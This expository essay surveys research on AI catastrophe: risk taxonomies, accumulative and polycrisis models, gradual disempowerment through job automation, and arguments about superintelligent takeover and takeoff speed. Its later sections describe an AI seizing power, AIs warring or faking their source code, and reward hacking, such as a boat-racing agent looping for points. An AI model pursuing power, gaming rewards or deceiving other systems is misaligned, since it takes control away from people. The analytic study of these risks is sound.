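- Entity: do humans, AIs or both act?
- Polarity: does the harm come from one agent or from several interacting?
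- Linearity: do the causes form a simple chain, or do they feed back on one another?
- Reach: does the harm extend to people outside the activity?
- Order: is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one?

Chin also breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the grid attack, the hazard is a model that can find and exploit software flaws, the event is the failure of the grids, and the consequences include deaths in hospitals and homes. The attack is intentional, and the AI causes harm by succeeding at its task. The blackout is a first-order effect, and riots over food would be a second-order one. This describes the risk more fully than "malicious use" does, and it shows that addressing only the first-order harm would leave part of the danger.

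The labels still require judgement. Chin classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those involved in the activity. But most victims of a man-made plague would have had no part in it. Also, none of the seven dimensions measures how powerful the AI is. "Competency" concerns whether the AI succeeds at a harmful task, which a narrow system can do.

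### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts catastrophes by how the harm develops. In a decisive catastrophe, a sudden event on a huge scale causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes permanent collapse. "Decisive" here describes the event and does not imply that anyone holds a decisive strategic advantage.

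Her example of a decisive catastrophe is the AI that turns the world into paperclips. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing in the economy or politics is strong enough to stop it. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems instead of one. It spreads through particular parts of society, such as finance or the media, and does not reach everything at once. It also grows more slowly, with some recoveries along the way, as separate problems make one another worse.

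Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos and news have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. AI trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, while the false stories already circulating turn them against one another and make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

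The trigger in her story closely resembles the grid attack, and her scheme shows how much its effects depend on what came before. The same software might cause a terrible month in countries with emergency supplies and trusted officials, but a collapse in countries that had lost both.

Simultaneous blackouts on three continents are a large shock, however, and one could reasonably call them a decisive event that happens to strike at a bad time. The accumulated damage made the difference if a healthier society would have recovered from the same blackouts, and mattered much less otherwise. It is not obvious from her story whether a healthier society would have recovered.

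Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. This connectedness is a good reason to think a collapse could spread worldwide, but not that it would be permanent. COVID-19 reached almost every country, and their societies survived it. Her argument is therefore stronger for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, and she allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis limited to catastrophic risk.

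Another objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to monitor the harms more closely. But anyone monitoring them would have to know when the damage was approaching a dangerous level, and she leaves finding such thresholds to future research. Until someone finds them, almost any run of bad years could seem to confirm the hypothesis. She sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative catastrophe less plausible than the decisive kind, but she does not estimate the probability of either.

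To guard against decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she prefers a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction between these two kinds of risk to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of existential threats would have to become more complicated to include other mechanisms. Similarly, a simple fault tree can include a blackout and a loss of public trust as conditions, but it cannot easily show how each makes the other worse over several years.

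### When harms make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes in more detail how this could happen. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. In Bales's model, AI causes several distinct harms, which interact to make the total harm much worse than the sum of its parts, and large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

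Suppose a blackout alone would kill 10,000 people and a disinformation campaign alone would kill 1,000. If false reports during the blackout sent people away from working hospitals, and the two together killed 30,000, the interaction would account for 19,000 of the deaths.

Bales mainly argues that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest that leaves governments less able to act. Repeated emergencies may exhaust money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong. Rich people may also be slow to demand a solution because they can protect themselves. After a grid attack, people with private generators would have less reason to pay for a sturdier grid. Emergency services that had spent weeks coping with the blackout would be less prepared for an epidemic.

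In Bales's account, the crisis can begin in a world where no one actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues a single goal without limit. He describes three main ways it could end in existential catastrophe. A small group might gain extreme and lasting power, people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, or an AI might seize power. The AI might need less ability to do so than the usual arguments assume, because a society in crisis would be easier to overcome.

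Two of these endings do not require a sudden collapse. A dictatorship could tighten its hold year after year while society kept functioning, so someone looking for the final shock that Kasirzadeh describes could miss it.

The step from compounding harm to permanent ruin is the weakest part of the model, and Bales calls his three routes speculative. He leaves out most of AI's benefits, including the possibility that it will help defenders of computer systems more than attackers, because he is examining how things could go badly wrong. His model gives a reason to study polycrisis, which is all he claims for it, but it cannot show how likely a polycrisis is.

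### Stage and mechanism are separate

It is tempting to assume that early-stage catastrophes would be gradual and late-stage ones sudden, but all four combinations are possible:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | Terrorists use narrow AI to design many deadly viruses and release them together | Job losses, manipulation and cyberattacks weaken societies until a blackout brings them down |
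| Late-stage | A superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclips | AIs that already control the world slowly divert resources from human needs |

A decisive event does not require a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh wrote her definition with one in mind, but noted that her argument also applies to AI with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in a narrow domain.

An accumulative process can also begin in one stage and end in another. In the takeover that Bales describes, ordinary systems do the early damage and a more powerful AI then takes control. The catastrophe is late-stage, but people who worked only on controlling the final system would miss many earlier opportunities to prevent it.

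The grid attack could fit either cell in the early-stage row. Its stage depends on how capable the attackers' model is, while its mechanism depends partly on the condition of the countries they attack. Spare transformers and emergency services that people trust could keep a blackout from becoming a collapse, even if the model were just as capable.

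## Can AI that takes jobs bring about a catastrophe?

Most people treat unemployment and extinction as quite different risks, since a new job or a welfare payment can make up for a lost job but nothing can make up for extinction. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. People on Twitter mocked the senator, because Altman had meant that AI might kill everyone.

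Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, calls the mockery reasonable but thinks the two threats may be closer than they seem. If AI replaced almost all human work, people might become so powerless that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. Turchin and Denkenberger had imagined a different path from unemployment to catastrophe, in which people with nothing to do lose themselves in entertainment and drugs. Whittlestone's concern is that people would lose power, so it would apply even if they were happy without work.

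### How lost work could become lost power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer both on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But economies and governments also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee without the farmers, drivers and baristas having to care about her, because they all want to earn money. She has money to spend because her employer, who doesn't have to care about her either, wants her work.

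If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, employers would have less reason to pay people, and the money would go to whoever owned the AI. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to tasks that machines could not do, but an AI capable of almost any cognitive task could do the new ones too. Strikes would no longer put pressure on employers, who could run their businesses without the strikers. Firms that kept people in charge out of caution would tend to lose customers to firms that did not.

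Governments would also depend less on people. Today they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and keep order. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers who will obey, and they sometimes refuse. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Companies that profited from replacing people could also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. People might therefore lose political protection as their economic power shrank.

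Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this with the "resource curse". Countries that depend on oil are often worse at raising ordinary people's living standards than countries with more varied economies, partly because a government that can fund itself by selling oil does not need revenue from a skilled population. Drago likened AGI to coal or oil in an earlier essay of the same name, because only very rich organisations could develop it and only a few would control it. A government or company that earned its money from AI would gain little from educating people.

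Drago and Laine worry that power could end up with a few people who own the AI and no longer need everyone else, while Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves. The catastrophe would be early-stage if the owners of AI that was not superintelligent came to run the world. If AIs came to hold decisive power, it would be late-stage, even though a long series of ordinary business decisions had led to it.

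People might still be well off after losing most of their influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and pays 60 of them to workers. If output rises to 1,000 and workers' pay rises to 80, workers are a third richer, but their share falls from 60 per cent to 8 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and regard it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen goals. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment could meet Turchin and Denkenberger's definition of a catastrophe, which requires extinction or the end of civilisation.

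Whittlestone notes that the argument rests on several debatable assumptions: that AI will become better than people at most cognitive tasks, that firms will automate most valuable work, and that people will fail to keep high-level control of the AI in the economy. Even if firms could automate most work, whether they would do so depends largely on the cost.

### Why a machine's cost limits a wage

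Suppose a company pays an illustrator £20 an hour, and an AI can do an hour of her work in three minutes on a large computer that costs £200 an hour to rent. The AI's work would cost £10, so a company that cared only about the drawings would have no reason to pay her more than £10 an hour. If the rent fell to £10 an hour, the most she could charge would be 50p an hour.

A common reply is that people would stay in work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a computer can draft 100 contracts or draw 20 illustrations in an hour, while a person can produce only one of either. Each illustration the computer draws means five fewer contracts, while each one the person draws means only one fewer. The person and the computer's owner both gain if the person draws illustrations and trades each one for,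 say, three contracts.

Comparative advantage guarantees that the illustrator gains from trading, but the gain may be far too small to support her. If contracts sell for 10p each, she earns the value of three contracts, or 30p, an hour. That is more than the 10p she would earn by drafting contracts, but she cannot live on it if food and rent cost her £5 for every hour she works.

*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* (Benzell and Fradkin) describes a popular version of the same reply, in which people are like ants to an AGI, but it might still trade with them because it would have other uses for its own time. The paper suggests that *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) formalizes this idea.

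Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more valuable, but it can grow without more supplementary work. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may stay entirely human because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

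In the long run, someone whose work AI also does earns

wage = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replace the most computationally demanding work that the person's skill allows, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce. People who do work that AI leaves alone earn less than this, since otherwise firms would automate their work too. Wages stay above zero, but they stop rising with the economy.

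Labour's share of income therefore shrinks as computing grows. If Q is the total computing power available and H is the amount needed to replace everyone's work, then

labour's share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

Workers receive at most half of all income when Q equals H, and at most 1 per cent when Q is 99 times H.

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, compared with eight billion people. Computing would have to grow at least 80,000-fold before the formula limited labour's share to a half. The limit might fall to a half much sooner if AI can do a job with far less computing power than a brain uses, as a calculator already does with arithmetic.

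Workers' share of income can shrink without their pay falling. Restrepo shows that if computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs, total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If wages did fall below that level, some workers could set up a town without AI and produce what they used to produce. Earning 50p an hour would not be a hardship for the illustrator if AI had made food and housing as cheap as contracts.

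However, this result applies to the total, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gained. It can also fail if production needs another scarce input, such as land. The town without AI needs fields, and the owner of a data centre might outbid it for them. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because wages and rents together would still rise. But the higher rents would go to landowners, and someone who had only their labour to sell might still be unable to afford food, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

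Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion* that Restrepo's results describe a world with both AGI and abundant computing power. The labour market of 2026 had neither on the scale he assumes, so it can show at most whether the first steps the argument describes have begun.

### What has happened to jobs so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

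Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if they had kept pace with the rest, so the shortfall was 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from young workers losing their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

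Some details suggest that AI contributed to the declines. They were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people used it to help with their own work. But there was little adjustment in base pay, so the data do not yet show AI pushing wages down as it would in Restrepo's model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

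Remote work might explain much of the decline. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that junior staff are harder to supervise and train from a distance, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people instead. They also found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings (1 would mean an identical order).

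One study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In separate estimates, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When both effects were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

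The timing gives their explanation some support. The Harvard economist David Deming observed in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the decline, although it could have made it worse. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

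Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap they found persists when they account for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's data. One study counted employed young people until June 2026, while the other measured the junior share of new hires only until 2025. Because AI and remote work affect nearly the same occupations, modest changes in method can also change how much of the decline each seems to explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of their revised study, that their estimates have become more sensitive to such choices once they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has established by how much.

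Even if AI caused the whole gap, people would still be far from disempowered. The argument requires people in general to lose most of their economic value, but the gap affects one age group in some occupations, and total employment was growing. The gap does resemble an early step that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which firms stop investing in human skills before AI can fully replace them. A firm that hires no juniors now will have fewer experienced staff in ten years, and so more reason to rely on AI.

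Labour's share of national income would better indicate how far the process had gone than the number of young accountants or programmers with jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share separately from that of other capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems.

### Could people live well without wages?

If AI made a country ten times richer, a modest tax could support everyone. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Chin maps a pathway in which people displaced by AI cannot afford the basics, and likewise expects much of the protection to come from meeting their needs.

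Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government depends on its citizens for taxes, but that dependence would reverse if they lived on its payments. Someone who joined a protest might risk her only income, while the government would lose nothing if she stopped working. Whittlestone similarly distinguishes giving people money from giving them power. She suggests that humans might need to keep some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure because of the power those jobs carry, even if AI could do them better.

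If every citizen owned shares in AI companies, they might be better protected than by a monthly payment. The shares could carry votes, and nobody would have to ask the government for an income each year. But the shares would be worth something only while courts enforced the owners' rights, so people would still depend on the protection of a state that had little need for them.

The comparison with oil does not show that such a state would turn against its people. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large income that does not come from ordinary taxpayers. However, Norway still needs its people to work as teachers, police and soldiers. No government has been able to do without its people altogether, so there is no direct evidence on whether democracy would survive if one could.

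### Could voters act in time?

Voters have the most leverage at the start, while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes. Job losses are also easier to notice than most dangers from AI and could lead to political action. A democracy might use this early period to spread ownership of AI and strengthen its courts and elections.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a country that limited automation might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Paul Christiano made a similar point in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He added that people might not agree that anything was wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while, and the way they were gradually losing control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

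In Restrepo's model, when people might notice depends on how scarce computing power is. If it is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. Voters would then have a long time to act but little reason for alarm, even as their share of income fell. If computing power is plentiful and the only obstacle is learning how to automate each job, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when AI learns to do its last remaining task. Voters would be more alarmed but have less time to act. In either case, laws passed early would have to last into a period when citizens had less power to defend them.

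The process might also slow itself down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Building data centres requires investors, customers and enough political stability, and mass unemployment could threaten all three. An economy can fail many of its people and still attract investment, so it would be unwise to rely on such a slowdown, but the possibility weakens the case that disempowerment would continue until it was permanent.

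### Would aligned AI protect people without jobs?

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) traces both dangers to AI agents that are more capable than people and have different goals. Such agents might kill everyone in a single attack, or they might win "in a trillion small familiar ways", by being better workers, investors, political strategists and persuaders. Grace thinks that if AI cared about people in the right way, people could lose their jobs without facing extinction.

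Kulveit and colleagues do not think that aligning individual AI systems would be enough. A company's AI might raise profits, a ministry's AI might cut costs and a campaign's AI might win votes, each doing exactly what its users ask. Together, these systems might leave ordinary people with little influence, even though nobody asked for that.

This disagreement comes partly from different definitions of alignment. Grace means AI that cares about humanity, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mean AI that follows its designers' intentions. An AI loyal to its owner will protect people without jobs only if the owner wants it to. Aligned assistants could still help those people understand new laws or organise a campaign, provided they could afford assistants as capable as those that companies and governments use.

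### Is job loss a cause or a symptom?

Grace thinks that asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction is like asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. She sees unemployment as the most visible part of a wider loss of power. If people lost their jobs but kept all their other ways of gaining influence, she would expect a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. She considers that scenario implausible because an AI that could do everyone's job would probably also be better than people at politics and persuasion.

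On this view, job loss is mainly a symptom of people being less capable than AI. Lack of work does not by itself make people powerless. Most pensioners have no job, yet they have incomes, property and votes, and politicians pay close attention to them. But pensioners live among workers whom employers and governments still need, and their position might not be as secure if nobody were needed.

According to the argument about governments, rulers have a reason to look after people because they need their work. That need could disappear even if everyone still had a job. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that AI might never automate most of today's work because the work is not important enough to replace. People might therefore keep their jobs. But Restrepo also points out that if half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, whereas in his AGI economy nobody would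 miss them. If they went on strike, restaurants and theatres might close, but the power stations and the police would carry on. The unemployment rate alone would not show that citizens had lost this leverage over their government.

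## Why do some hold that only AI that takes over the world matters?

People who hold the world-taker view can accept that AI could destroy livelihoods or help a terrorist make a pathogen. They think humanity would survive those disasters and could then rebuild and take precautions against a repeat, but could do neither after a superintelligence had taken control of the Earth.

### What could go wrong after a takeover

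The best-known late-stage pathway is a superintelligence with the wrong goal, such as one that turns the world into paperclips. Such an AI could harm people without disliking them, because most ambitious goals require energy, land and computers, and an AI pursuing one would eventually seek resources that people need. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is less likely to kill people for the atoms in their bodies than earlier writers thought, because living people might be useful to it. But keeping the Earth habitable could take a lot of resources. An AI that had moved most of its work into space might surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth in the dark.

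Writers have argued about this pathway for more than twenty years, and the case for it is the most developed of any late-stage pathway. That case still rests on reasoning about what almost any goal would lead a powerful system to do, since nobody has observed a superintelligence.

An AI might instead pursue a flawed version of a good goal. An AI that wanted to prevent suffering might kill everyone to rule out a tiny chance of endless suffering. One that wanted to keep people safe might lock them up so that they could not hurt themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that learns human values from the most popular television series and builds a paradise modelled on *Game of Thrones*.

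Small-scale versions of this problem have already occurred. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a sceptical essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled, hitting the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish line. The program could do no harm, though, and anyone watching could see the mistake.

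War between powerful AIs might kill everyone as a side effect, much as a nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it. An AI that cared about people could even put them in more danger, because a rival that did not care could blackmail it by threatening to release a deadly virus. Turchin and Denkenberger considered this pathway underexplored, because most researchers expected one AI to outrun the rest or several AIs to reach an agreement. They guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI, all within two years of one another and evenly spread. One team would then succeed about every seven days:

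730 days ÷ 100 teams ≈ 7 days

A gap of a week might be too short for the first AI to take control, so several could become powerful at the same time. But if only five teams were serious contenders, the gap would be nearly five months. The AIs might also avoid war by showing one another their source code and agreeing on a common goal, although Turchin and Denkenberger note that an AI could fake its code. Their estimate shows how a war could become possible, but not how likely it is.

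The most speculative pathway is that a system on which everything depends halts, and Turchin and Denkenberger themselves think this is improbable. Besides the bugs and philosophical doubts described earlier, they suggest that an AI might lose control of its surroundings while restarting to install an improved version of itself. It might also find a way to reward itself without doing any work, and then do nothing else. They cite Alan Turing's proof that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But engineers can still prove that some particular programs will keep running, and they can build backups for the rest.

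### The argument in four premises

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, differ in emphasis. Together they supply an argument with four premises:

1. Only a superhuman adversary can defeat all of humanity's defences.
2. AI may pass from roughly human ability to that level quickly.
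3. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.
4. If people lose control at that level, they cannot correct the failure.

A pandemic or a war tends to leave survivors in places it does not reach, but a hostile superintelligence could search for them and respond to whatever they tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does.

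The third premise draws on how developers make AI. A modern model is a neural network containing billions or trillions of numbers, which training adjusts automatically. Developers cannot read its goals from those numbers, or correct a bad goal as they would correct a line of code. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training favours systems that pursue goals, because such systems do better at most tasks. They add that training gives developers no reliable way to choose those goals. They therefore think it extremely unlikely that a superintelligence built with current methods would share human values.

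If all four premises are true, people will survive to learn from every AI disaster except a takeover by a superintelligence. The earlier disasters therefore seem to matter less. In line with this reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt to the development of large general-purpose systems, but might exempt narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse a shorter argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The longer version adds reasons to think people would not discover and fix the problem along the way.

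### Who accepts it?

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), sort experts' published statements by what they expect advanced AI to do:

| | Dominance doctrine | Extinction doctrine | Replacement doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence likely soon? | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Could people control it? | Its makers probably could | Not with the methods they are likely to have | AI is unlikely to become that powerful |
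| Expected result | One country or company dominates the world | Humanity dies out or permanently loses power | AI takes over much human work, but states and economies survive |
| Clear example | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yann LeCun, an AI researcher |

Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines agree that a superintelligence could defeat everyone else, but they disagree about whether its makers would still control it. The belief that a superintelligence could be this powerful is therefore more common than the belief that AI will kill everyone.

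Amadori and colleagues go further and claim that almost every expert who expects superintelligence soon thinks people could not control it if they built it before solving alignment. They offer no survey to support this. They all work for either ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, or Conjecture, an AI company. Their paper is useful for understanding the positions, but not for estimating how many people hold each one.

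Many experts also fit more than one doctrine. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet both have written essays about a future in which AI does most jobs while the economy and the system of states survive. Amadori and colleagues count these essays as examples of the replacement doctrine.

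Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ just as widely. Amadori and colleagues list more than 95 per cent for Yudkowsky, 50 per cent for both Paul Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei, and zero for LeCun. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Amodei's includes deliberate misuse.

The three doctrines leave little room for early-stage catastrophes. Someone who expected narrow AI to help terrorists kill billions of people would disagree with the replacement doctrine, which rules out such disasters, but would not have to believe that superintelligence is coming. Eight years later, this somewhat supports Turchin and Denkenberger's complaint that the dangers in between are neglected.

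### Does a takeover require superintelligence?

Turchin and Denkenberger cite Kaj Sotala (2016), Alex Mennen (2017) and Christiano (2016) as suggesting that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without much recursive self-improvement, perhaps by producing weapons or by being very good at strategy. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala added a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough power to cause a catastrophe but not necessarily to rule the world. For example, an AI that couldn't win a war might still get its way by credibly threatening to kill a billion people.

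Large numbers of AI systems could also make up for the limited ability of each one. Suppose a company ran a million copies of a system that was as clever as a good engineer and worked ten times as fast. Together, the copies could do the work of ten million engineers. No copy would be superintelligent, but the group might achieve things that no human organisation could. We could keep the first premise by calling the whole group a superintelligence, but then the danger would start with systems of ordinary ability, and testing one copy might not reveal it.

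Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the premise that AI will ever be far more capable than people who have AI to help them. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power from their tools. Computers easily beat people at chess because it rewards fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like that, and that many involve so much chance that skilled people already perform about as well as possible.

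They make two predictions whose failure could prove them wrong: AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that was unusually good at raising money for charity would not refute the second prediction, because people often give to charity willingly.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Forecasting improved when Philip Tetlock identified unusually good forecasters, and again when researchers found better ways to combine people's predictions, so someone who had declared the best pundits of 1980 unbeatable would have been wrong. The group also defends the word "superintelligence" by joking that it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but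 nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that this misses their point. They agree that human performance can keep rising, and expect AI to help raise it. But they deny that an AI working alone would far outperform people using the same technology.

This reply works only if people contribute something to the partnership. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than copy its moves. If the same became true of running a company or planning a military campaign, people would keep their formal authority but lose to a competitor whenever they overruled the machine. The first premise would then be much more plausible.

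Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent this by limiting what AI systems can do. A company could give each system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible and shut it down automatically if it crossed a safety limit. These precautions are sensible for an office or a hospital, but Narayanan and Kapoor expressly exclude military AI from their analysis. An army has strong reasons to give AI access to weapons and to let it act faster than an officer can check. Their case is therefore weakest for military AI, which might also be the easiest route to a takeover.

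### How fast could AI get there?

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, each atom that splits may cause others to split, and the reaction either dies out or grows depending on whether the average is below or above one. Similarly, suppose that each improvement to an AI leads to *k* further improvements on average. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads to this many in all, including the first:

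total improvements = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the process keeps growing. A small change in an AI's ability to do research could therefore turn steady progress into an explosion.

But an explosion doesn't have to be quick. If *k* is 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes a week if a round takes a day, and seven years if a round takes a year. Some rounds may be slow because developers have to train and test a new model, or wait for a factory to make better chips.

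The philosopher David Thorstad doubts in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that such growth would continue for long. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each advance takes more effort than the last. In the chain-reaction picture, *k* would fall as the AI improved. A more capable AI would also be better at finding difficult ideas, so the outcome depends on whether its ability grows faster than the difficulty of its research.

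Christiano expects a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky does. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy has recently taken more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would change life faster than anyone alive has experienced. Unlike in Yudkowsky's picture, very powerful AI would be in wide use before superintelligence arrived, and people would have seen it go wrong and had some time to respond.

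El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that sixty years after Good proposed an intelligence explosion, nobody has observed one. In his chart, AI's errors fall from 2012 to 2025 without any sudden acceleration. He also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

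These figures prove little. El Louadi calculated the smooth curve from the growth in computing power, using a formula in which errors always fall smoothly, so the curve could not have shown a jump. And a model that already answers 90% of questions correctly cannot gain another 16 points. His claim that people had devised every major advance in how models work was stronger, but AI has since taken on more of the research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests.

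The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. It also models what follows as a smooth curve rather than a sudden jump, though the curve becomes very steep. Progress on such a curve can be gradual at first and rapid later, so El Louadi's smooth trend would not refute the forecast even if he had measured it directly.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their own doubts on what happens outside the laboratory. After Edison opened his first power station, electricity took nearly forty years to make much difference to productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to become better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they could not learn by crashing, whereas a chess program can lose millions of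 games without harming anyone.

The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The slow progress of self-driving cars may therefore reflect how little AI learns from each hour of experience, and that rate of learning could improve. The group also thinks that the speed of change depends on the boldest users, not the average hospital or factory. The users who matter most in its forecast are governments, armies and AI companies, and the companies can use a new model in their own research immediately.

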